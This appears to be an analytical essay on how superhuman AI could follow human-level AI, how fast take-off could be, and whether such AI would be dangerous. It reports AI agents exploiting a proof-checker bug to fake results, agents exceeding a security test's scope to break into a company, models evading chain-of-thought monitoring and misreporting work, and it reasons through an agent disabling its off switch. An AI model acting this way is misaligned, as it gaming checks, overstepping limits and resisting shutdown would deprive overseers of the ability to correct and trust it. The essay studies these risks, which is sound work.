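Superhuman AI could follow human-level AI even if the feedback argument fails. AI might never speed up its own development, because improvements become too hard to find or there are too few chips to run experiments. But the methods that brought AI to the human level might still take it further, and a computer program has advantages over a person even if it reasons no better.

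*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mainly at Google DeepMind, is the fullest study of these possibilities. It describes four routes to superintelligence: more compute and data, new kinds of algorithms, large groups of AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. Only the last needs AI to do AI research. The paper defines human-level AI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is an easier standard than matching experts. It defines superintelligence as outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and doing so perhaps ten times faster. An AI could therefore fall short of this definition and still be far better than the best individuals, which is all the inference requires.

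### More hardware and larger training runs

The simplest route to superhuman AI is for companies to keep doing what they do now. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, spending on AI hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. People could keep all three trends going for a while without help from AI, although researchers would still have the usual difficulty finding new ideas.

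A lack of money may limit AI progress sooner than a lack of ideas. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. If a frontier training run costs $1 billion today and costs keep growing at that rate, one in five years would cost more than $500 billion. Companies are still finding the money for now. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

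Top scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Compute has grown exponentially over the same period, so each additional point has required multiplying compute by roughly the same factor. If this pattern continues above the human level, people can build AI that surpasses the best experts without relying on AI to improve itself, as Chalmers's extension premise requires. This source of progress stops if compute stops growing.

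### Faster copies and more of them

A system that only matched human experts would still have an advantage if it ran faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 one company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. At that speed, a year of human thinking takes about a week. The forecast assumes large gains in algorithmic efficiency beforehand, so it isn't a pure case of progress without self-improvement. Faster thinking also doesn't shorten a clinical trial or a month-long experiment.

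A company can also run many copies, because the chips that train a model can afterwards run it. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that those chips would be enough for millions of copies. Chan and colleagues reach their estimate of twenty million researchers by dividing the number of tokens OpenAI can generate in a day, about 10¹³, by the 5 × 10⁵ that a day's research takes, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. Because the estimate measures work per day, an agent that finishes a day's research in half an hour already counts as many researchers, and multiplying the twenty million by a further factor for speed would count speed twice.

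The range covers only uncertainty about how many tokens a day's research takes. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI takes no more compute to run than today's models and that OpenAI uses all its inference compute for research and none for customers.

Chan and colleagues adapted their method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 analysis that shows how much the estimated number of workers depends on the conversion from computing to people. It estimates OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and compares three conversions.

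| Basis of comparison | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|
| Human thinking speed, about 240,000 tokens in a working day | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks of known human length | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Computing power of a human brain, about 10¹⁵ operations a second | About 100,000 |

Epoch AI combines the two token-based methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

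The assumption about running costs may matter most. If the first expert-level system needed a thousand times as much compute for a day's work, the number of researchers would fall from 20 million to 20,000, still more than the roughly 10,000 people who worked at all the leading AI companies in 2025. The shortfall might not last long. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold fall would take three to just over four years.

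### Whether numbers can replace talent

Counting researchers makes even superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues define it, look absurdly easy to reach, because it ignores that much of the work can't start until other work has finished. Fifty thousand experts working for ten years do 500,000 years of work. By head count alone, twenty million expert-level researchers would do the same amount in nine days.

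*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A second factory doubles output, but a second research team may add nothing, because it can repeat the first team's discoveries. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, but not to remove the limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress.

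An enormous number of mediocre researchers may also be unable to replace one genius, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. If twenty million researchers worked independently, and each had one chance in a million of solving a problem in a given year, at least one would almost certainly solve it that year. But copies of a model share its biases, so if one copy misses the solution, the others probably will too. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working alongside Niels Bohr might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins. Teams of AI researchers are much less varied than human teams today, though better training could eventually make them more varied.

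A rare success is also useless unless someone can recognize it. In mathematics, a proof checker can pick out one correct proof from a million attempts, so making many attempts is a fair substitute for talent. No comparable tool exists for choosing a research direction, so a company with a million proposals would still have to decide which to pursue.

### Shared learning and teams of specialists

People pass on what they know slowly, through speech and writing, while copies of a model can exchange complete records of their work. If the copies are identical, a company can also average the weight updates computed from each copy's experience and apply the result to all of them. A million copies that each worked for a day would together gain about 2,700 years of experience. Epoch AI thinks AI might learn missing skills very quickly this way.

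Current models can't pool experience continuously, because their weights stay fixed once training ends. Genewein and colleagues describe learning on the job as an open problem, and they warn that watching someone else act isn't always enough to learn how to act. Pooling experience is also a kind of feedback, since the work of one AI system helps train a better one. But it doesn't require AI to be good at AI research, so it could continue even if automated research failed to accelerate progress.

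Specialized systems could also divide up work as a company's staff do. Human organizations already solve problems that no member could solve alone. Genewein and colleagues imagine fully automated corporations that need few layers of management because the chief executive could talk to every employee directly. In today's groups of agents, however, specialization is often superficial, such as giving the same model different instructions, and the gains come mostly from working in parallel. Nobody yet knows which kinds of problems larger groups would solve better, or how quickly the effort of coordinating them would grow.

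### Obstacles on these routes

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow or stop progress beyond the human level, and something that might offset each.

| Obstacle | What might offset it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Money, chips and energy can't keep pace | Revenue from AI and greater efficiency |
| Current neural networks turn out to be inadequate | New methods |
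| Research gets harder | More capable and cheaper AI researchers |
| AI can't form new concepts | Groups of agents, or learning through interaction |
| Nobody can measure general ability above the human level | Tests that AI helps to create |
| Governments or the public force a slowdown | Competition between companies and countries |

They don't estimate how serious any of these is, and call each an open question. Several of the offsetting factors involve AI helping to improve AI. If that help proves weak, as this section supposes, the obstacles would hinder the other routes more than the table suggests.

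The least familiar obstacle is the difficulty of forming new concepts. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author, argues that AI trained on human writing may only recombine ideas people have already had. For example, a model trained only on texts from before Newton seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. A model with this limit might still be superhuman through speed and memory, and groups of such models might do better still, but it would be weakest at the discoveries that change a field. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be useful evidence about whether AI can form new concepts, once mathematicians understand its ideas.

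Measurement is a more immediate problem, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others adopted the trick, so more compute would have produced more false successes. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organizers, but they could not stop the cheating.

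### Whether the human level is a natural stopping point

General measures of intelligence have no special mark at the human level. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two more of the co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*, proposed this one:

score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum (Σ) covers every environment that a computer could simulate. For each environment, V is the total reward an agent can expect, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. The scale is continuous, and its maximum belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which no computer can run. Simple approximations to AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of compute for steady gains. The scale therefore leaves room above the human level in principle, but the theory doesn't establish how much of that room can be reached with a feasible amount of compute.

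The record of particular fields is more informative. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, five months later. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. Chess took much longer. A program first entered a human tournament in 1967, and a computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. Today's chess programs are far stronger than any person. AI has also passed human level in one part of AI research. In Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, Claude went from below the level of a skilled person to far above it in eleven months.

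In other fields AI has stayed at or below human level. The leading models still make mistakes on visual questions that most people find easy, and Claude is worse than people at choosing research goals. Genewein and colleagues add that models struggle to make reliable decisions in interactive environments.

The difference seems to depend on where the training signal comes from. A Go program learns from who won, which doesn't depend on how well people play. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, learned from structures that laboratories had measured, so its examples were better than any person's predictions. A model that imitates human writing has fewer examples to learn from once it matches the best of them, and human graders may not recognize an answer better than their own. The human level can therefore be an obstacle for some training methods, even though it isn't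 a limit on intelligence.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to plateau near the human level, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. Their conclusion is convincing for work with checkable results, but AI could still pause near the human level for a long time on work that only people can judge.

### How soon these routes could lead to superhuman AI

Genewein and colleagues think a company could run about twenty times as many copies of its automated researchers within hours by taking chips from other work. If expert-level AI were cheap to run, the company might have superhuman output within weeks on problems that can be split into parts and have checkable answers, though this would fall well short of superhuman ability across most intellectual work.

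The broader result depends more on continued growth in effective compute, and nobody knows how much growth would be enough. The table uses a thousandfold increase as an example, with growth rates from *From AGI to ASI*.

| What continues to improve | Growth per year | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11-fold | 3 years |
| Hardware and algorithms, with level spending | 4.5-fold | 4.6 years |
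| Hardware alone, with level spending | 1.5-fold | 17 years |

Without feedback, superhuman AI would arrive several years after human-level AI if present trends hold, and perhaps decades after if spending levels off and better algorithms become hard to find. These routes don't support a general leap within months, except under the strictest definition of human-level AI, which requires it to match people at everything. AI that met that definition would probably already be far ahead of people in most fields.

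## How long the step to superhuman AI would take

Take-off is the period in which AI passes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It would probably last several years without feedback from automated research, and estimates that include this feedback range from days to years. People disagree partly about how AI research works and partly about what "fast take-off" means.

### Three meanings of "fast"

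The most obvious meaning is speed in calendar time. According to the research group AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a take-off slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Other people mean a sudden jump, with no intermediate systems to give warning. Others again mean that one project gets so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter. Each of these can happen without the other two:

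- **Speed alone.** Five companies automate their research in the same month, and each makes ten years of progress in the following year through many small improvements.
- **A jump alone.** A new training method suddenly lifts one company's models well above the trend. Progress then returns to its old pace, and rivals copy the method.
- **A lead alone.** One company improves its AI by 40% a year and its nearest rival by 20%. After twenty years of smooth progress, the leader's AI is about 22 times better.

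Faster progress does make a lead more valuable, however. If progress becomes ten times faster, a three-month lead is equivalent to two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

The distinction also affects how people could respond. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a gradual take-off as leaving time to test AI slightly below human level and to involve governments. But in that case the outcome would depend on many competing companies and countries, none of which could control it. A sudden take-off would give little warning.

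### A self-rewriting mind or an economy of small advances

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated take-off in a series of blog posts, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" means an extremely rapid gain in ability. Yudkowsky argued that a single AI system could improve itself enough to take over the world.

Yudkowsky argued mainly that the processes that produce improvements have so far hardly changed. Evolution produced complicated animals but rarely improved natural selection itself, and people developed modern science with much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could redesign itself would remove this limit. In his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the returns on a bond, which turns linear growth into exponential growth. He expected self-improvement either to level off or to accelerate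 sharply. Growth at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a condition he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

A wider range of returns to research effort (r) would allow a gradual takeoff than this suggests. If r is close to 1, as many estimates for AI software are, progress speeds up or slows down so gradually that people could follow it for years.

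In reply, Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve one another until it can dominate most industries, and asked what would make such a plan believable. The nearest real example he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that good tools need "thousands of small insights", usually from a large community of builders and users.

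Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had fed back too weakly into the team's own abilities. This is a fair distinction, since better software would give a company with automated researchers more researchers or faster ones, which it didn't do for Engelbart. Hanson also objected to the mathematics, arguing that growth usually has dozens of interacting causes and that a model with only two that speed each other up makes an explosion look too easy.

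Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than about whether one project would get far ahead of the others. Hanson had extrapolated from past growth to an economy that might double every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year. Yudkowsky said that a foom lasting two years would be fast enough for his argument. Hanson answered that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of.

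Hanson expected a leader to gain a larger lead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and a smaller one when ideas leak or competitors share standards. The evidence on whether AI progress depends on a few crucial choices is mixed. Most of the 77 records in the public training contest came from small improvements, but Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes produced most of the gain in training efficiency that they could reconstruct.

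The small gaps between competitors support Hanson so far. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by forecasters who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the best Chinese models about four months behind the best American ones on one index, though it adds that the true gap may be larger. But ideas now spread partly because researchers talk to one another and change jobs, so a company whose researchers were copies of its own model might keep its discoveries to itself for longer.

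### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom summarized the problem of take-off speed in a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of well-directed effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes.

Suppose an AI system scores 100 points on some scale and does all the research on itself, supplying one unit of effort a month for every ten points. If each new point takes one unit of effort, it gains ten points in the first month, or 10%. At 200 points, it supplies 20 units a month, and its growth depends on whether recalcitrance, the effort needed for each new point, has changed.

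| Effort per point at 200 points | Points gained per month | Monthly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units (recalcitrance has halved) | 40 | 20% |
| 1 unit (no change) | 20 | 10% |
| 2 units (recalcitrance has doubled) | 10 | 5% |

Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low in some cases, and considered a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence within days or weeks plausible.

The formula helps organize the arguments but can't settle them. Recalcitrance is effort divided by results, so nobody can measure it for improvements that haven't been made yet. The growth equation adds a specific assumption about how the difficulty changes, which researchers can compare with data.

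### Christiano's case for continuous change

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that change would be continuous but still very rapid. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so someone would build slightly less powerful AI before anyone built incredibly powerful AI. The earlier AI would already have transformed the economy and the balance of military power by the time the more powerful AI arrived.

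Christiano proposed calling a take-off slow if world economic output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. At 3% a year, which is closer to normal, doubling takes about 23 years. So even a "slow" take-off would involve growth far faster than normal.

The test doesn't measure continuity very well, because smooth technical progress can have a sudden effect on the economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI might have little effect on total output until shortly before it becomes transformative. A comment on that post gives a simple model in which total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year.

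If human output stays at 100, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from about 1 to 100, so the total almost doubled, from about 101 to 200. A little growth in human output would complete the four-year doubling, and the take-off would count as slow.

If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI output rises from 12.5 to 125. Total output has risen by only about an eighth over the previous four years, so the take-off counts as fast, even though AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases.

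Developments since 2018 mostly support Christiano's view that progress would be continuous, since each leading model has followed a series of slightly weaker ones. The economic part of his argument remains open. AI can already do a great deal, but most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had not yet seen it affect their firms.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* presents a detailed model of continuous take-off. It estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them, accounting for AI's help with research along the way. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson predicted that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do them all, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow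 within another year. The article describes this path as continuous but still terrifying, like skiing down Mount Everest.

Davidson's model also put AGI in 2040, which now looks late. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson assumed, and that his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with newer data. An error in the date would not show that the model's estimate of take-off speed was also wrong.

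### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the full automation of AI research. They assume that each human researcher gives way to 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. The company's computing power stays fixed. They then run many simulations, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

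| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits, at the recent pace | 6 to 16 years | 11 years |
| How many times the pace doubles when parallel labor doubles | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

In each simulation, r falls steadily and reaches zero when software reaches its limits, so there is no singularity. Davidson and Houlden measure the results in years of progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024. The step from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three such years. They assume that software contributed half of that progress, so software alone has to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one.

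The table compares their results with a much simpler calculation that uses only their range for the immediate speed-up and assumes the new pace never changes.

| Progress achieved | Probability in the simulations | Probability if the initial pace simply holds |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
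| At least 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop makes almost no difference to the probabilities, because simulations in which progress accelerates roughly balance those in which it slows. Whether a year brings at least three years of progress therefore depends mainly on how much a 900-fold increase in labor can achieve with the same chips. The feedback loop matters much more for shorter bursts of progress.

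Davidson and Houlden had little direct evidence about the immediate speed-up. Five AI researchers who answered a survey estimated that overall progress would speed up by a factor of 2 to 20, and a simple economic model gave a factor of 15 for software. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI will already have found the easier improvements.

Their estimate of r also depends on a series of judgments. They start at 1.4, based on computer vision data, and double this to 2.8 because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after pretraining. They then lower it to 3 because the compute available for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because some past gains depended on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen before full automation. Several of these adjustments are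 larger than the gap between the final figure and 1.

The distance to the limits is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ operations, and that a human brain uses about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. On these figures, AI would need a ten-thousandfold improvement to learn as efficiently as people do. They then allow for a further improvement of ten thousand to ten billion times from ways of doing better than the brain, such as more relevant training data. They describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

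Some of the speed-up may already have happened, which is another reason for caution. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, full automation would bring a smaller further speed-up than a comparison with 2020 to 2024 suggests.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known recent account of a fast take-off is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A fictional company, OpenBrain, has nearly automated programming by early 2027. Its AI then speeds up research on better AI, and the company reaches superintelligence about a year after it automates programming. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. They considered 2027 one of the most likely years for take-off, but did not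 expect every detail to come true.

*AI 2027* estimates how long people would need to develop superhuman AI without AI's help, and then how much AI would shorten the work. Davidson and Houlden relied more on r, and their simulations give only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its method with a model that puts more weight on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. Once AI does all the programming, better programming helps less and less, because researchers run short of compute for experiments. Better taste makes each experiment more informative. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress accelerates without more chips. In the simulations, the step from fully automated research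 to superintelligence sometimes takes months and sometimes stalls until the company gets more compute.

With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated programming, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. A take-off as fast as the one in *AI 2027* is possible on this view, but less likely than not.

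The forecast dates have moved in both directions. The December model put automated programming three to five years later than its predecessor did. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that AI is progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. This is a good result for a forecast that many readers thought extreme, but it tests only the part of the scenario before take-off.

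The same update predicts a somewhat slower take-off, because the model now includes the time needed to retrain AI with each set of improvements. Davidson and Houlden found that retraining made hardly any difference, but they assumed that training runs could keep getting shorter as progress sped up. If training runs have a minimum length, as Ord expects, very fast take-offs are less likely. One author of the update also gives a 25% chance that steps missing from the model would make take-off last at least six months.

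### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement disappears once the starting points are clear.

| Source | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Days or weeks plausible |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that can do 20% of jobs | Significantly superhuman AI | Up to about four years |
| *AI 2027* | Automated programming | Superintelligence | About a year |
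| Davidson and Houlden | Full automation of AI research | Three years of further progress | Probably within a year |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated programming | Superintelligence | Probably within three years |

Davidson's four-year estimate covers most of the period in which AI gradually takes over human work, while Davidson and Houlden's estimate starts only after AI has taken over all AI research, so a person could accept both. The estimates also have different end points, and three years of progress might not be enough to reach superintelligence.

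The remaining disagreement concerns a few inputs. The pace at the start depends largely on how much a huge workforce can achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Whether that pace rises or falls depends on the returns to research, or the growth of research taste. How long progress can continue depends on the distance to the limits of software. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold, while Davidson and Houlden expect several factors of ten. A tenfold gain equals only about one year of recent progress. A take-off lasting days or weeks would require AI to discover, train and deploy improvements within hours, which looks much too fast for systems that companies currently take months to train.

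On this evidence, a take-off of one to several years after full automation is more plausible than one of days or weeks. A few months is possible if the immediate speed-up is large and the returns to research stay high.

### Choosing to go slower

These recent estimates describe how fast AI companies could move if they chose not to slow down. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems or check that they are safe. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. A decision to slow down, which is what Chalmers calls a motivational defeater, could stretch a one-year take-off over many years.

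Anthropic called for that option in June 2026, saying that the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI so that society and safety research could keep up. Nolan (2026) reports the company's strict conditions in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to agree to stop on the same terms, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Anthropic pointed to arms-control treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model.

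The conditions exist because of competition. If a company is three months ahead and pauses alone for six months, its rival takes the lead and superhuman AI arrives only about three months later. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to train a model only if it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone".

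A fast take-off makes an agreement more valuable and harder to keep. A company that secretly continued for a few months could make progress that would previously have taken years. Inspectors can count missiles, but counting chips would not reveal a software explosion, which needs no new chips. Inspectors would have to know what each company was using its chips for.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic meant its proposal seriously, which came only days after the company had filed confidentially to go public. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he doesn't think the call is genuine and sees "zero chance" of a slowdown, because some competitors would never agree. Only his doubt about competitors bears on whether a pause would work.

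*AI 2027* runs into the same difficulty. In its story, a rival Chinese project is only a few months behind when a committee of officials and company staff has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the committee chooses to slow down, and the company uses its short lead to switch to a safer way of building AI. Lifland says the writers also tried to describe a good outcome that didn't depend on solving the safety problem within two or three months, but they struggled to find political assumptions that made a longer slowdown realistic.

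## Whether superhuman AI would be dangerous

Forecasts of take-off end with superhuman AI, and people who worry about them usually assume that superhuman AI would be dangerous. But great ability isn't enough to make a system dangerous. Chess programs are far stronger than any human player, and they threaten nobody. The step from "superhuman" to "dangerous" needs three more premises:

1. **Harmful aims.** The system has aims that conflict with people's basic interests, or it serves people who have such aims.
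2. **Means to act.** The system can pursue those aims, because it has access to computers, money, machines or human helpers.
3. **Failed correction.** People don't notice the problem in time, or they notice it and can't stop the system.

Companies are already giving AI agents the means to act, because an agent that can't run code or reach the internet is of little use to most customers. Most of the dispute is therefore about what aims a superhuman AI would have and whether people could correct it.

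### Whether intelligence brings good aims

In 2012 Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence in this sense is skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and that skill doesn't determine which goal to pursue. For example, the chemistry that helps a researcher design a medicine would also help a poisoner. If Bostrom is right, a machine could be highly intelligent without being good, contrary to what some people expect.

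Chalmers associates the main objection with Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If there are moral truths and good reasoning leads to them, a superhuman reasoner should discover them much as it discovers theorems. Critics usually reply that knowing what is right is different from caring about it. A fraudster may understand exactly what an honest person would do and use that knowledge to seem honest. So the objection works only if moral knowledge motivates every mind that has it, which philosophers have disputed for centuries. Even then, a system could be superhuman at chemistry or hacking without reflecting on its own aims.

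The orthogonality thesis is fairly easy to defend because it is a weak claim. It implies that harmful aims are possible at any level of ability, but not that they are likely. AI companies train models on human writing and reward helpful behavior, so a model's aims should at least resemble the ones its developers intended. How close the resemblance is, and whether it holds in unfamiliar situations, depends on how well the training works.

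### Why a harmless goal can lead to harmful conduct

A system might cause harm even if nobody gave it a harmful goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would have reasons to do many of the same things, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence.

Suppose an agent's only aim is to finish a year-long task, and there is a 10% chance its operators will switch it off first. Its chance of finishing is 90% if it leaves the switch alone, and 100% if it can disable the switch without hindering the task. Disabling the switch is then the better plan, even if the agent doesn't fear death or dislike its operators.

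The main objection to this argument is that it describes an idealized agent that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences. A chess program selects moves in order to win, but it never protects its power supply because it evaluates only moves on the board. Developers train language models to follow instructions, including instructions to stop, and they can penalize a model for interfering with its operators.

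These measures help, but companies increasingly want agents that can work for days on difficult goals and get around obstacles. Penalties also deter an agent less when it is less likely to be caught. In the example, a penalty of more than a tenth of the task's value is enough to deter interference if the operators always catch the agent, but the penalty has to exceed half of the task's value if the agent expects to be caught only one time in five. An agent that cared about its operators' permission for its own sake would leave the switch alone even when unobserved, but its training would have to produce that concern. Instrumental convergence is therefore best understood as a pressure that training can counteract, and the danger depends on how reliably it does so.

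### The state of alignment in late 2026

Alignment means getting AI to do what people intend, and to act well when they haven't made their intentions clear. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether a system tries to accomplish the goal it has been set, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to good principles in unfamiliar or adversarial situations. A system with only goal alignment would work just as hard on a criminal's goals as on legitimate ones.

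Developers use two main methods. The first is to reward behavior that fits a written set of principles, usually with another AI model as the judge. This can be very effective in ordinary cases, but it relies on the model applying what it learned to situations its training didn't cover. When about 1,200 OpenAI agents went beyond the scope of a security test in 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, they respected a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of other values they had been taught.

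The second method uses what a model learns from human writing. Developers add texts that encourage good behavior, or steer the model towards the better-behaved characters it has learned to imitate. Pachocki worries that later training can undo this. A model under enough pressure to achieve very hard objectives may learn to rationalize, reinterpreting principles that still sound good until they permit whatever achieves the objective.

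Since neither method is reliable, developers also need to check what a model has learned. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company tries to reward only the results of this reasoning and not the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less dependable for three reasons:

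- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning down.

Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to solve these problems, for instance by combining the written reasoning with measurements inside the network. But he expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how much developers can trust their monitoring.

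The evidence on whether newer models behave better is mixed. Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out one kind of unsanctioned attack in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. Both could be right, since a model can improve in most situations and get worse in a few. Chan and colleagues, including Pachocki, write that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

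This evidence suggests that training usually works but fails in ways developers don't foresee, and that the failures are getting harder to detect, though it doesn't establish that today's models have lasting harmful aims. A superhuman system would face more unfamiliar situations than any current model, so good average behavior now is weak evidence about how it would act.

Pachocki concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and hopes companies will slow down voluntarily. Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defenses against dangerous AI. Kahn (2026) calls this argument circular in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, because it means responding to powerful AI by building more powerful AI.

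The two positions are compatible if companies build defensive systems only as fast as they can check them. But the argument for building defensive systems depends on someone else building dangerous AI in the meantime, so it would be much weaker if everyone slowed down together. Kahn also quotes OpenAI's admission that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned, fully self-improving AI.

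### Why speed adds to the danger

If developers could build an aligned system only by trial and error, they would need time to find the errors. Suppose a thorough safety review takes three months. If a company trains a new generation of AI every year, it can finish reviewing one generation nine months before the next arrives. If it trains a new generation every month, three newer generations will exist by the time the review ends.

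A fast take-off would probably also leave fewer people able to do the review. People learn how AI systems fail largely by building them, and once AI research was fully automated, people would no longer need to build them. The company could use other AI systems for the review, but Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem and report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee.

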